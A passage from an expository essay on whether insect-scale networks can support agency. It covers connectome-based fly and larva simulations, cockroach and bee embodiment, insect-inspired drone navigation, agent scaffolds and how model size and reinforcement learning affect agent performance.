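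They also enlarged the larva's network up to fivefold by adding neurons with similar connection patterns between sensory, internal and output cells. Accuracy on the photographs rose steadily with size and stayed above that of the size-matched comparison network. The added neurons copied only the broad statistics of the real wiring, which suggests that, for this task, adding neurons with roughly the right connections helps even without reproducing that wiring exactly.

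A version of the same network with 232,912 trained parameters also solved 59% of the chess puzzles it was given, after training on 10,000 games. But a trained graph network processed each position first, and its input already marked the possible moves and which were legal or captures. A larger version solved 91.7% and beat a language-model-style network with nine million parameters, but only when Yu and colleagues added a conventional search that looked six moves ahead. Nobody ran these puzzles with a shuffled connectome or with the connectome removed, so the connectome may have contributed very little.

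Other designers copy the general layout of an insect's brain but not its actual connections. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) describes a controller with separate parts for heading, memory and movement. The heading part starts as a ring, as in the central complex. The memory part has 512 cells, of which 32 are active at any time, as in the mushroom body. Four small controllers generate candidate actions to stabilise, avoid, approach or explore, and another part weights these candidates. The task was to reach food in a flat simulated world while avoiding obstacles and a moving predator.

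| Controller | Parameters | Final score, mean of six runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect-inspired modules | 476,063 | −2,799 | 964 |
| Single network with memory | 464,133 | −3,778 | 628 |
| Single network without memory | 438,021 | −4,728 | 772 |

The modular controller did best, but this is weak evidence that the modules helped. If they made no difference, a gap as large as that between the top two controllers would still turn up about 7% of the time. Training broke down in the network without memory, where nearly every update hit the limit meant to keep training stable, so we can learn little about insects from beating it. The modular controller also got extra training terms that pushed it towards decisive choices.

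All the controllers performed poorly. Each step spent close to the predator costs at least 26 points, so a score of −2,799 means spending roughly a hundred of the 256 steps within its reach. An earlier experiment with three runs produced the same ranking but much better scores for all three, which suggests that results on this task vary a lot. Staples acknowledges that the modular controller's results were the least consistent.

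### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington deliberately mismatched brain and body. They connected a simulated fly body to a simulation of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, and kept the connections between those neurons fixed. The worm's network received the fly's sensory signals, and a second, trained network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. After reinforcement learning, the simulated fly walked much like a real one.

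A little trigonometry shows how this could work. Suppose the worm's network produces just two waves a quarter of a cycle apart, sin(t) and cos(t). To walk, each of the fly's six legs needs the same rhythm with its own delay d, and

sin(t − d) = cos(d) × sin(t) − sin(d) × cos(t)

Each leg needs only two trained weights, cos(d) and −sin(d), to get its delay d from the same two waves. Twelve weights would coordinate six legs, and 302 neurons offer far more than two signals to mix. Engineers call the general method reservoir computing. A fixed network, which can be random, turns its inputs into many different signals, and training only has to find a useful combination of them. Yu's larval network works the same way.

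Brunton's team warned from this that if a trained network stands between a connectome and a body, lifelike walking is no evidence, as is often assumed, that the connectome does what it does in the animal. This doesn't show that wiring never matters. Minnick and colleagues had no trained interface, so nothing in their system could hide a bad connectome. Jin and colleagues had trained networks on both sides of the connectome, but could still detect a difference between real and shuffled wiring because they gave the shuffled networks the same training.

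The team thought a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, but they didn't test this. Reviewers for the journal eLife asked for that test and for one with a shuffled version of the worm's network. They also questioned whether the result is as meaningless as it looks, because worms crawl by bending rhythmically and flies walk rhythmically. The training might have found a real rhythm in the worm's circuit and used it to move the legs. One reviewer expected the worm's network to do worse at something like navigating by sight. We may therefore learn more from the experiment about how easy walking is than about connectomes in general.

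Brunton's team rushed to finish the study after the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced in March 2026 that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. In the company's video, a simulated fly walked to food, groomed itself and ate. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Shiu's brain model supplied the neural activity, and the company hand-picked a few neurons to control the fly's movement. DNa01 and DNa02 controlled steering, for example, and another neuron set the walking speed. Separate controllers trained to imitate real flies then moved the legs. The company described the fly's simulated vision as "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on the fly's behavior.

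In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who studies neural circuits at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly. He is probably right about the walking, because the controllers produced it. When the fly turned, groomed or ate did depend on the simulated brain, but Eon hasn't published a comparison with a rewired one. Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, conceded to The Transmitter that the simulation wasn't a full copy of a fly.

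The release of the male fly's connectome set off a wave of similar demonstrations in September 2026. People connected it to Doom, Minecraft and Super Mario 64. Gizmodo (2026) describes a Doom project in which each frame stimulated sensory neurons and damage activated two dopamine cells. For *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the source code of the demonstrations he could find. Most didn't run a complete loop from sensing to movement. The simulated fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had practised one track so much that it could play it almost without looking, but it failed on others. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome itself, and Mineault thinks the fly's wiring was irrelevant in those.

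### When wiring replaces training or size

Measured wiring matters most when nothing else in the system can learn. Minnick's network could not learn a route from the smell receptors to the mushroom body's output neurons, so it depended on the evolved one. When Jin's team let the parts around the brain learn, a shuffled network recovered much of the lost performance, and its error at the hardest turn was within a few degrees of the connectome's. The wiring then acts as an inductive bias. Even before training starts, it makes some things easier to learn than others. FlyGM copied the expert in fewer training steps than the other networks, so the fly's wiring reduced the training needed even where it wasn't essential.

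It is hardest to tell what the wiring contributes when the trained readout is powerful and the only measure of success is whether the body looks right. The simplest check is to train a shuffled network through the same interface for comparison. Researchers can also test the system in situations it hasn't practised, just as a new track would expose a Beat Saber player that had memorised only one. A third check is to compare the simulated neurons with recordings from real ones. The vision model that Eon borrowed had fixed connections among 64 types of cell, and its remaining properties were trained on a visual task. It then predicted the activity of neurons across the fly's motion-sensing pathways, which a network that had merely found some way to do the task would have been unlikely to do.

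No experiment has yet measured how much larger an ordinary or shuffled network must be to perform as well as the connectome. Jin's team tested only one size of ordinary network, and Yu's team compared its enlarged larval networks only with networks of the same size. Staples compared three designs of about the same size.

These tasks also cover only the simpler parts of agency. Turning, following a smell and learning to avoid it need feedback control and a learned value. The chess puzzles require planning, but a conventional search program did it in the version that scored 91.7%.

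## What the body and its movements contribute

Embodiment is the contribution that a body, its senses and its movements make to behaviour through continuous feedback from the world. Claims about its importance vary widely in strength. The mildest is that the body's mechanics do part of the control, which leaves less for the brain to do. A stronger claim is that animals move in ways that make the world easier to sense. The strongest is that only things with bodies can be agents. Insects and robots provide good evidence for the two milder claims, but AI agents that exist only as software are a serious problem for the strongest.

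### Legs and ears that do some of the work

In 2002 the biologists Devin Jindrich and Robert Full strapped tiny cannons to the backs of running cockroaches. The recoil pushed each insect sideways at nearly ten times its normal peak sideways speed. The insects' sideways speed began to fall after 13 milliseconds on average, and they had recovered after 27 milliseconds, without having to take a new step.

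The fastest known cockroach reflexes take about 13 milliseconds, so the nervous system had very little time to detect the push and respond. Jindrich and Full's explanation is that the splayed legs act like springs and shock absorbers. If x is how far the body has moved sideways and v is its sideways speed, the legs push back with a force of

F = −kx − cv

The stiffness k and the damping c depend on the legs, the muscles and the posture, and no neuron has to calculate F. If damping alone slowed the body, with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the sideways speed would fall to 37% of its initial value after 10 milliseconds and 7% after 27. A very fast reflex may have helped, and the nervous system still sets the stiffness by tensing the muscles.

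Flapping wings also resist some disturbances. When a fly spins, one wing moves through the air faster than the other, and the difference in drag slows the spin. But hovering insects are unstable in other directions and would soon tip over if their nervous systems didn't keep correcting them.

Roboticists started to take the body seriously in the 1980s. Moravec's Stanford Cart had stopped about every metre to build a model of the room. Rodney Brooks, who knew the Cart from his student days, built robots at MIT that had no such model. His six-legged robot Genghis, from 1989, weighed about a kilogram and ran on 57 small programs, most of them copies of the same leg controllers. Nothing in Genghis represented the ground, yet it clambered over rough surfaces because each leg reacted to what it touched. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, since a robot can look again instead of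 remembering. That works for walking, but a bee flying back to a feeder two kilometres away can't see it and has to remember where it is.

Barbara Webb, who later modelled path integration in bees, used robots in the 1990s to study how a female cricket finds a singing male. A cricket's ears are on its front legs, and an air-filled tube connects them, so sound reaches each eardrum from both outside and inside. Suppose the ears are a quarter of a wavelength apart and sound needs a quarter of a cycle to pass through the tube. For a male singing on the left:

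- At the left ear, the sound inside has travelled to the right ear and back through the tube, so it is half a cycle late. A crest outside coincides with a trough inside, and the eardrum moves twice as much as it would with the outside sound alone.
- At the right ear, the sound outside and the sound inside are both a quarter of a cycle late. They push equally on the two sides of the eardrum, which doesn't move.

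At twice the pitch, the same sum gives zero at both ears, so the anatomy also filters out songs at the wrong pitch. Webb's robots imitated the ears with two microphones and a circuit that delayed and subtracted their signals. The robots turned towards whichever side responded first and could correct their course with each new syllable. They found the loudspeaker, and when two loudspeakers played, they usually went to one instead of heading between them. A very simple mechanism is therefore enough to track a song, though crickets may not use exactly this one.

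Researchers are now trying to model the body in as much detail as the brain. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a news report in Chinese, describes work that Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026. His team reconstructed a fly's body from high-resolution images and linked each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it. They also linked thousands of bristles and other receptors to their sensory neurons. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns like those in living flies. Activating these neurons while the simulated fly walked forwards made it turn.

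This is a better-grounded link between brain and body than the hand-written rules of Minnick and colleagues or the trained network in *The digital sphinx*, which could make a fly's body walk using a worm's neurons. But McGill's team also used machine learning to fill in what the maps leave out, so shuffling the nerve cord's wiring would still be a useful control. Researchers could also keep the model's wiring and change the leg stiffness or remove the bristles to see how much the walking depends on them.

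### How bees judge distance and speed

A bee's eyes are too close together to judge distance by comparing their two views, as people do. A moving bee can use a different cue, because nearby things sweep across its view faster than distant ones. This apparent movement is called optic flow. If a bee flies at speed v past an object directly to its side at distance d, the object's image moves across the eye at an angular speed of

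ω = v / d (in radians per second)

The neuroscientist Mandyam Srinivasan and his colleagues showed that bees rely on this speed. *Honeybee Navigation En Route to the Goal* (1996) reviews experiments in which bees flew along a tunnel 12 centimetres wide to reach sugar water. Both walls had vertical stripes, and the bees kept to the middle. When the team moved one wall's stripes in the direction of flight, the bees flew closer to that wall, and when the stripes moved the other way, they flew further from it.

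This is what happens if a bee balances the image speeds in its two eyes. Suppose it flies at 30 centimetres a second and the left wall's stripes move with it at 10. The balance requires

(30 − 10) / d_left = 30 / d_right

Since the two distances add up to 12 centimetres, the bee should fly 4.8 centimetres from the left wall and 7.2 from the right. The team's predictions of this kind, based on measured flight speeds, agreed well with where the bees flew. The bees also stayed in the middle when the stripes on one wall were four times as wide as those on the other, so they weren't just counting how many stripes passed per second.

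Bees also use image speed to control their own speed. In a tunnel that narrowed and then widened, they slowed down and then sped up, keeping the image speed of the walls about the same. When they land, they keep the image speed of the ground roughly constant. One bee kept it at about 480° (8.3 radians) a second. By the formula, it flew at 83 centimetres a second at a height of 10 centimetres and at 8.3 centimetres a second at a height of one centimetre. It therefore reached the ground almost at a standstill without having to know its height or speed.

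A bee can measure distance by adding up image speed over a whole flight. Image speed at any moment is v/d, so the total is the distance flown divided by d, however fast the bee flies. To test this, researchers trained bees to find sugar water partway along a tunnel 3.35 metres long, then took the food away and watched where they searched. In still air, bees took 7.2 seconds on average to reach the place where they first turned back. Against a headwind they took 10.1 seconds but still searched in about the right place. A bee that timed its flight would have turned back after only about 70% of that distance.

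Bees searched for the food too close to the entrance in a narrower tunnel, where the walls pass faster, and too far in when the tunnel was wider. When the stripes ran the length of the tunnel, so that flying produced almost no image motion, the bees flew to the far end and back without pausing where the food had been.

This way of judging distance depends on the surroundings, so it can go badly wrong. Srinivasan, Zhang and colleagues (2000), in *Honeybee Navigation*, watched the waggle dances of bees that had found food in a short, narrow tunnel. The bees had flown only about six metres inside it but danced as if they had flown roughly 200. Such errors matter much less outdoors, where bees from the same hive fly over the same landscape, because the dancer and her followers misjudge the distance in the same way.

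### Scanning a flower

Movement may also help a bee recognise what it is looking at. Bumblebees fly slowly past a pattern at close range before they choose, and they often inspect only part of it. *A neuromorphic model of active vision shows how spatiotemporal encoding in lobula* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of this behaviour, in which a bee moves sideways past a picture and takes in five overlapping views. Signals from these views pass through several layers to 50 neurons that represent the lobula, the part of the bee's visual system that feeds the mushroom body. Signals from earlier views have longer delays, so all five arrive at a lobula neuron together. An edge that moves in the right direction at the right speed therefore produces a strong combined response.

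Before teaching the model any task, the team showed it 50,000 short sequences taken from 100 pictures of flowers and natural scenes. The model received no rewards, but its connections adjusted, and each lobula neuron came to respond to edges at particular angles and speeds. When the team scrambled the pictures' pixels, this structure didn't develop. The team then trained 20 simulated bees, which differed in their random mushroom body wiring, to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign.

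| How the simulated bee looked at the signs | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Lower left corner, 0.1 metres a second | at least 98% |
| Lower half, 0.1 metres a second | at least 96% |
| Faster scan, 0.3 metres a second | 70% |
| Whole sign, 0.1 metres a second | 60–63% |
| Staying still | 60% |
| From 10 centimetres away | no better than guessing |

Scanning the whole sign was hardly better than staying still. The simulated bees did well only when they scanned a small, informative part at the right speed. MaBouDi and colleagues found that the lobula neurons then responded more differently to the two signs. They measured this as the angle between two lists of firing rates, one for each sign. For two neurons, responses of (10, 2) and (2, 10) are 67° apart and easy to tell apart, while (10, 8) and (8, 10) are only 13° apart.

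The score for staying still probably underestimates what a motionless eye could do, because the network had adjusted to moving pictures. A fairer control would give a second network the same number of still pictures and then test it without movement.

An older model, described in *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence on How Simple Feature Detectors* (Roper, Fernando and Chittka, 2017), suggests that such a network could do quite well. It had eight lobula neurons, did not move or learn, and matched many results from real honeybees. One version told every pair of patterns apart when they were centred, including two pairs that real bees confuse. But when the pattern moved sideways by half its width, this version's accuracy fell almost to chance, though the whole pattern was still visible. Combining signals from the two eyes made the network more tolerant of such shifts and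 more like real bees, but less accurate. A flying bee could avoid this trade-off by lining itself up with the pattern.

The 2025 model matches real bees in several other ways. It learned to tell apart bars at different angles, and spirals from their mirror images, and it applied what it had learned about stripe angle to new patterns. It learned to pick one human face from another but, like honeybees, failed when the faces were upside down. The match is partly built in, because the team took the model's scanning speed and viewing distance from real bumblebees. The model failed a harder task that bees can do, which requires remembering how bars are arranged in all four quarters of a picture. MaBouDi and colleagues think it needs longer, more flexible scans and a working memory.

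The team also reduced the number of lobula neurons. With 36, the model still did better than chance on signs, spirals and faces. With 16 it could no longer recognise faces, and with four it responded only to horizontal and vertical edges. In the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, Chittka, one of the researchers, calls the minimum numbers "staggeringly small". The numbers are very small, but they count the neurons in only one layer. In the full model, 625 neurons connect to 250 in the next layer through 156,250 adjustable weights, and the 50 lobula neurons come after that. Movement lets the model compress a picture into a few dozen signals, but the compression takes far more than a few dozen parameters.

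### Drones that fly home on a few kilobytes

Engineers building small flying robots have the same problem as insects. A conventional navigation system makes a detailed map, which can take hundreds of megabytes even for a modest space, and a tiny drone can't carry the computer for that. van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon (2024), in *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots*, gave a 56-gram drone a strategy based on ants and bees. On the way out, the drone periodically stores a heavily compressed panoramic picture. On the way back, it uses its own motion estimate to get near where it took the last picture, then moves until its view matches the picture. This cancels the accumulated error, and the drone starts on the next leg. It followed routes of up to about 100 metres and stored less than 20 bytes per metre, so a whole route took under two kilobytes.

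Bee-Nav, from the same laboratory at Delft University of Technology, doesn't need to retrace its route. Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, copied the short flights that honeybees make around the hive before their first long trips. The method works as follows:

1. The drone flies around its starting point and records panoramic pictures. Path integration gives the direction and distance home for each one.
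2. A small neural network learns to work out this home vector from a picture.
3. The drone flies away to do its job, then returns in a straight line by path integration.
4. Once it is near home, the network's output guides it the rest of the way and cancels the accumulated error.

The network can be small because it only has to work in the area around home. In simulations with the drone's actual amount of error, it had to cover only 3.84% of the total flight area to catch 99% of returning flights.

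| Method | Memory for navigation | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route following, van Dijk and colleagues | under 20 bytes per metre | about 100 m | followed the route home |
| Bee-Nav, smaller network | 3.4 kB | flights of 30–110 m | 100% returned to within 0.5 m |
| Bee-Nav, larger network | 42.3 kB | flights of 200–600 m | 70% returned to within 0.5 m |
| Smallest map-based flying robot that Ou and colleagues cite | 500 kB | an area of 4 × 5 m | not comparable |

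If each parameter takes four bytes, the smaller network has about 850 parameters and the larger one about 10,600. At one byte each, they would have four times as many. Either way, both are smaller than the networks in most of the insect simulations described so far.

The success rates are uncertain because the team made only four or five full flights in each environment. On the largest site, 80% succeeded in light wind and 50% in strong wind, which tilted the camera. The site was so open that the team had to put objects on the ground as landmarks. The smaller network wasn't accurate enough there, so the team used one twelve times as large. A good strategy reduced the size the network needed, but surroundings that were harder to recognise still required a larger one.

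Ou and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up a lot to save memory. A drone with a map can plan a route to any place on it, while Bee-Nav can only guide a drone back to one home. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee called the algorithm "interesting but not strikingly original". That seems fair, since a desert robot called Sahabot 2 used the same two strategies around 2000. But Sahabot 2's builders tested the strategies separately, and the Delft team showed that they work together outdoors.

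Other engineers are trying to shrink the hardware. In *How bee brains are shaping next-generation computer chips* (Cassauwers, 2026), the physicist Anders Mikkelsen says a lightweight conventional chip for this kind of navigation weighs over 80 grams and uses more than 7 watts, while a bee's brain runs on less than a hundredth of a watt. His group has made a laboratory prototype that uses light to work out its own position and can do nothing else. He expects it to be in practical use in about ten years. Zewe (2026) reports in *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers* that an MIT robot can now fly without the laboratory's motion-tracking system.

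### Agents without bodies

*The digital sphinx* describes animal intelligence as emerging from the interaction of nervous system and body, and the evidence from bees and cockroaches supports this. None of this shows that every possible agent needs a body, though arguments for that stronger claim usually start from animals.

A chess program is already an awkward case for the view that agency requires a body, since it plans many moves ahead without one. AI agents that write software are a better test because they have to deal with the effects of their actions. Such an agent has no legs or eyes, but it can change a program, run it, read the error message and try again until the program works. By the criteria for insects, that is feedback control with a stored goal. If its user says halfway through that the program is no longer needed, a competent agent stops without being retrained.

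Defenders of the strong claim can reply that the files, commands and error messages are the agent's body. But then "body" means anything through which a system acts and receives feedback, so the claim becomes true by definition and we can't use it to decide whether an AI model needs a robot to pursue goals effectively.

A better reply is that language models learned from text written by people with bodies. A model knows that a cup falls when someone lets go of it because many people have dropped things and written about it. This is a reasonable point, and it may also explain why many language models have been worse at handling objects than at writing code. But it would show only that bodies mattered in how these agents came about. A software agent doesn't need a body while it works.

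Feedback does seem necessary. When Minnick and colleagues replayed a simulated fly's leg commands after turning it by 30°, the fly almost never reached its target. A software agent that had to write every command in advance, without seeing any results, would fail at most long tasks for the same reason.

### Whether an agent scaffold works like a body

Software agents usually get their feedback through an agent scaffold, the software around an AI model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of action and feedback. Auto-GPT was an early example. A scaffold does some of what a body and its surroundings do for a bee.

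A scaffold runs the commands that the model writes and returns the results, much as a bee sees the effect of each turn. A language model on its own produces some text and stops, so the scaffold calls it again with the latest results until the task is done or the budget runs out. The scaffold also lets the model store information outside itself, in notes that it can write to a file and read later. The unfinished program is also a record of how far the work has got. Honeybees use their comb in a similar way, since a bee can continue from the edge that others have built without remembering how the comb reached that point.

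The comparison also helps to explain why an agent that relies on its own notes can build on an early mistake, much as path integration accumulates error with every metre. Bee-Nav corrects that error using views of the area around home, and a scaffold can do something similar by running tests that don't depend on the agent's notes.

Software agents can also choose what to look at. An agent that searches a large program for one function and reads only that part is loosely like an insect scanning the lower half of a flower. In both cases, choosing what to inspect reduces how much the network has to process.

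A body corrects many errors without involving the brain. A cockroach's legs start to absorb a push within milliseconds, while most corrections in a software agent's scaffold require another run of the whole model. Programmers can add some automatic corrections, such as a tool that rejects invalid edits, but they have to think of each one. Timing also matters less in software. A program with an error usually stays the same while the agent thinks, and the agent can often restore an earlier version, whereas a hovering bee uses energy all the time and can't undo a collision.

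Bodies and brains evolved together, while a developer can put the same model into a new scaffold in an afternoon. A scaffold is therefore more like a set of tools than a body. Changing it can alter what the agent can do without adding parameters, so the size of the model alone doesn't determine the agent's abilities.

The most important difference between a bee and a software agent is the feedback they receive. Geometry determines how a bee's movement changes what it sees. The formula ω = v / d holds wherever the bee flies, so a small circuit that measures image speed can rely on it. No comparable formula covers the results a software agent receives, such as error messages, web pages or customer complaints. To use them, the model has to understand language and know a good deal about computers and people. A scaffold can supply plenty of feedback, but it can't make that feedback simple enough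 for a network the size of an insect's brain.

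## What larger scale adds to artificial agents

A software agent repairing a payroll program may need the meanings of one database's error codes, the way an old programming language stores dates, and the fact that employers in some countries pay a thirteenth month's wage. None of these facts follows from the others, so a network that needs all three has to store each one, whatever its architecture.

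The best argument that size matters for agency is that open-ended work keeps producing situations that nobody prepared the agent for, and the agent then has to use whatever it knows. Insects, by contrast, act well in the few kinds of situation that evolution prepared them for.

In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. They found that the models could recall at most about 2 bits per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold about 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. If a fly's synapses could each hold 4.7 bits, as rat synapses seem to, the 28,415 learning synapses in the simulated fly brain of Minnick and colleagues would hold about 17 kilobytes. That is plenty for marking smells as good or bad, but far too little for an encyclopedia, even if the map has missed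 most of these synapses.

An agent with web access can look facts up, which weakens the argument somewhat. But it has to know enough to suspect that something is wrong and to choose a useful search, and every search uses up a step.

### Size and experience in reinforcement learning

Language models get better at predicting text in a smooth, regular way as they grow. Game scores are less regular. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, a network needs real skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but not much more to score 15 or 20. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, got round this by measuring performance in units of computation. They trained networks of many sizes on each game and defined a network's performance, I, as the least computation with which any of their networks could reach the same score. Measured this way, performance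 closely followed a simple relation:

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are positive constants that Hilton and colleagues fitted for each game. The first term on the right shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as it gets more practice. Performance is high only when both terms are small, so too few parameters or too little practice will limit it.

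Suppose that a and b are both 1, which makes β ½, and that the two terms start out equal. The equation then gives:

- Ten times the parameters with the same practice uses ten times the computation, but the network performs only as well as one trained with 3.3 times as much.
- An unlimited number of parameters with the same practice is worth only four times the computation.
- Ten times the parameters and ten times the practice uses a hundred times the computation, and none of it goes to waste.

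It follows that the best network size for a given amount of computation C grows as a power of C:

best N ∝ C^(1 / (1 + a/b))

The exponent was about 0.76 for a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2, and between 0.40 and 0.65 for StarPilot and two similar games. The best measurement for language models is around 0.5. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundred times the computation should go into a network ten times larger with ten times the practice, while with 0.76 it should go into a network 33 times larger with three times the practice. Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact exponents, partly because they measured networks at different points in one training run instead of tuning a separate run for each budget.

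They are more confident that, for the same amount of computation, the best network for most of these games was much smaller than the best network for predicting text or images, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. They suspect the reason is delayed reward. When many actions come before a reward, it is harder to learn which of them earned it, so the network needs more practice. They tested this on naming handwritten digits, a task with no real delay, by making the learning algorithm spread credit for each reward over many actions. The practice needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number of actions sharing the credit.

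Making these networks larger didn't make them learn quickly either. Hilton and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that even an infinitely wide network would need 18 million interactions to play StarPilot as well as a person does after a few games. That is about 10,000 times as much practice as the person needs, though people can already see when they start playing.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found a similar pattern in two board games, Connect Four and Pentago. They trained AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself, and its playing strength rose as a power of the parameter count with long enough training. They define strength so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of the first beating the second. With an exponent of 1, a network twice as large would win two games for each one it lost.

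### StarCraft and Dota

The two most famous game-playing agents of the period fit this account. Their networks were small by today's standards, and they practiced an enormous amount. The final version of AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that Cotra likened to a bee, had 139 million parameters and used only 55 million of them while playing. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which made it better than about 84% of ranked players. It then played against copies of itself and rival agents for 44 days, after which it was better than 99.8% of them.

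OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019, had about 159 million parameters. That is about three times the number of synapses in a fruit fly's brain and perhaps a sixth of the number in a bee's. OpenAI estimated that it played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota over ten months, compared with a little over two years for a professional who has played for 20,000 hours.

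Despite all this practice, OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and its programmers wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy. The team repeatedly carried a trained network over to a changed game or a larger design so that it wouldn't have to start again from random weights. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this method "surgery".

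These agents planned over tens of thousands of actions, so a network smaller than a bee's can support long sequences of purposeful action. AlphaStar couldn't have played Dota or fixed a payroll program, though. More parameters would have made both agents somewhat stronger, but a larger network can learn a wider range of skills only if its training covers them, and each agent was trained only on its own game.

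### A very large model that made a mediocre agent

Predicting text provides that breadth much more efficiently than playing games does. It also gives developers a reason to build networks far larger than reinforcement learning alone would justify. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. The machine learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the other stages more credit. In his account, pretraining (the first stage, on text) gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the agent scaffold lets it apply the knowledge.

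OpenAI's models of early 2025 offer a good comparison, because OpenAI released a very large model and a small one within a month of each other. GPT-4.5 was the company's largest model at the time and had little training in step-by-step reasoning. o3-mini was a small model that OpenAI had trained heavily, with reinforcement learning, to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either, but price gives a rough idea. These are OpenAI's own results, with its earlier general-purpose model GPT-4o for reference:

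| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million word fragments of output | $10 | $150 | $4.40 |
| Short factual questions | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Repairs to open-source programs | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance software jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o at everything, as expected if greater size helps, and the difference was large on factual questions. The small reasoning model, o3-mini, answered far fewer factual questions correctly but easily beat both on mathematics and on program repairs, which had to pass supplied tests. It did worst on the freelance jobs, possibly because they were messier and needed more general knowledge, though OpenAI may also have tuned it less well for them.

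METR measured a time horizon of about 30 minutes for an early version of GPT-4.5, longer than GPT-4o's but shorter than that of o1, a cheaper reasoning model. Two months after GPT-4.5, OpenAI released another reasoning model, o3, which reached 94 minutes on METR's tasks. In 2025, then, building a bigger network improved agentic skill less than training a smaller one to reason and solve problems.

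### Holding size fixed

GPT-4.5 and o3 differ in many ways besides size. The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison because it published its models' weights. It trained DeepSeek-R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, so the two have exactly the same 671 billion parameters, of which each uses about 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek then used R1 to write 800,000 worked examples and trained much smaller models to imitate them, which engineers call distillation. The company's January 2025 report on R1 gave results for all of them:

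| Model | Parameters | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 39.2% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Reinforcement learning doubled the mathematics score without adding parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model also scored higher than V3 in mathematics, with about a hundredth of the parameters. But it scored lower than V3 on the science questions, which depend more on knowledge, and the smallest model's science score wasn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. Among the distilled models, smaller networks scored lower on both tests, but a small model can keep much of its teacher's reasoning skill and much less of its teacher's knowledge.

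R1 improved much less as an agent. On the kind of program repairs that OpenAI tested, V3 solved 42.0% and R1 49.2%. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long. Training on mathematics puzzles transferred only partly to repairing programs, even in a network of that size.

Small models trained to repair software can do it well. In May 2025 Mistral released Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model trained on real problem reports from open-source projects. It solved 46.8% of the repair tasks, more than OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The two companies used different scaffolds, so the margin means little, but a model small enough to run on one good desktop computer still kept up with OpenAI's largest.

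Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried to measure this kind of progress. For each open-weight model, they estimated how many parameters a fixed family of reference models would need to match its test scores, then divided that by the open-weight model's actual parameter count. They found that the highest ratio doubled every three to four months. The tests were mostly question-and-answer benchmarks, which developers of small models have a strong incentive to train for, so the result probably overstates how quickly small models are catching up as agents.

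Large models are still needed. The distilled models learned from solutions produced by R1, which had to be trained first and is about twenty times larger than a 32-billion-parameter model. These worked examples let a small network skip a search that it probably couldn't have completed itself, much as an insect's genes specify wiring that took evolution a very long time to find.

### The growth of time horizons

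METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how agents have improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced them. To calculate one, METR fits a curve of an agent's chance of success against the time each task took skilled people, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) remeasured a number of models on 228 tasks:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
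|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |

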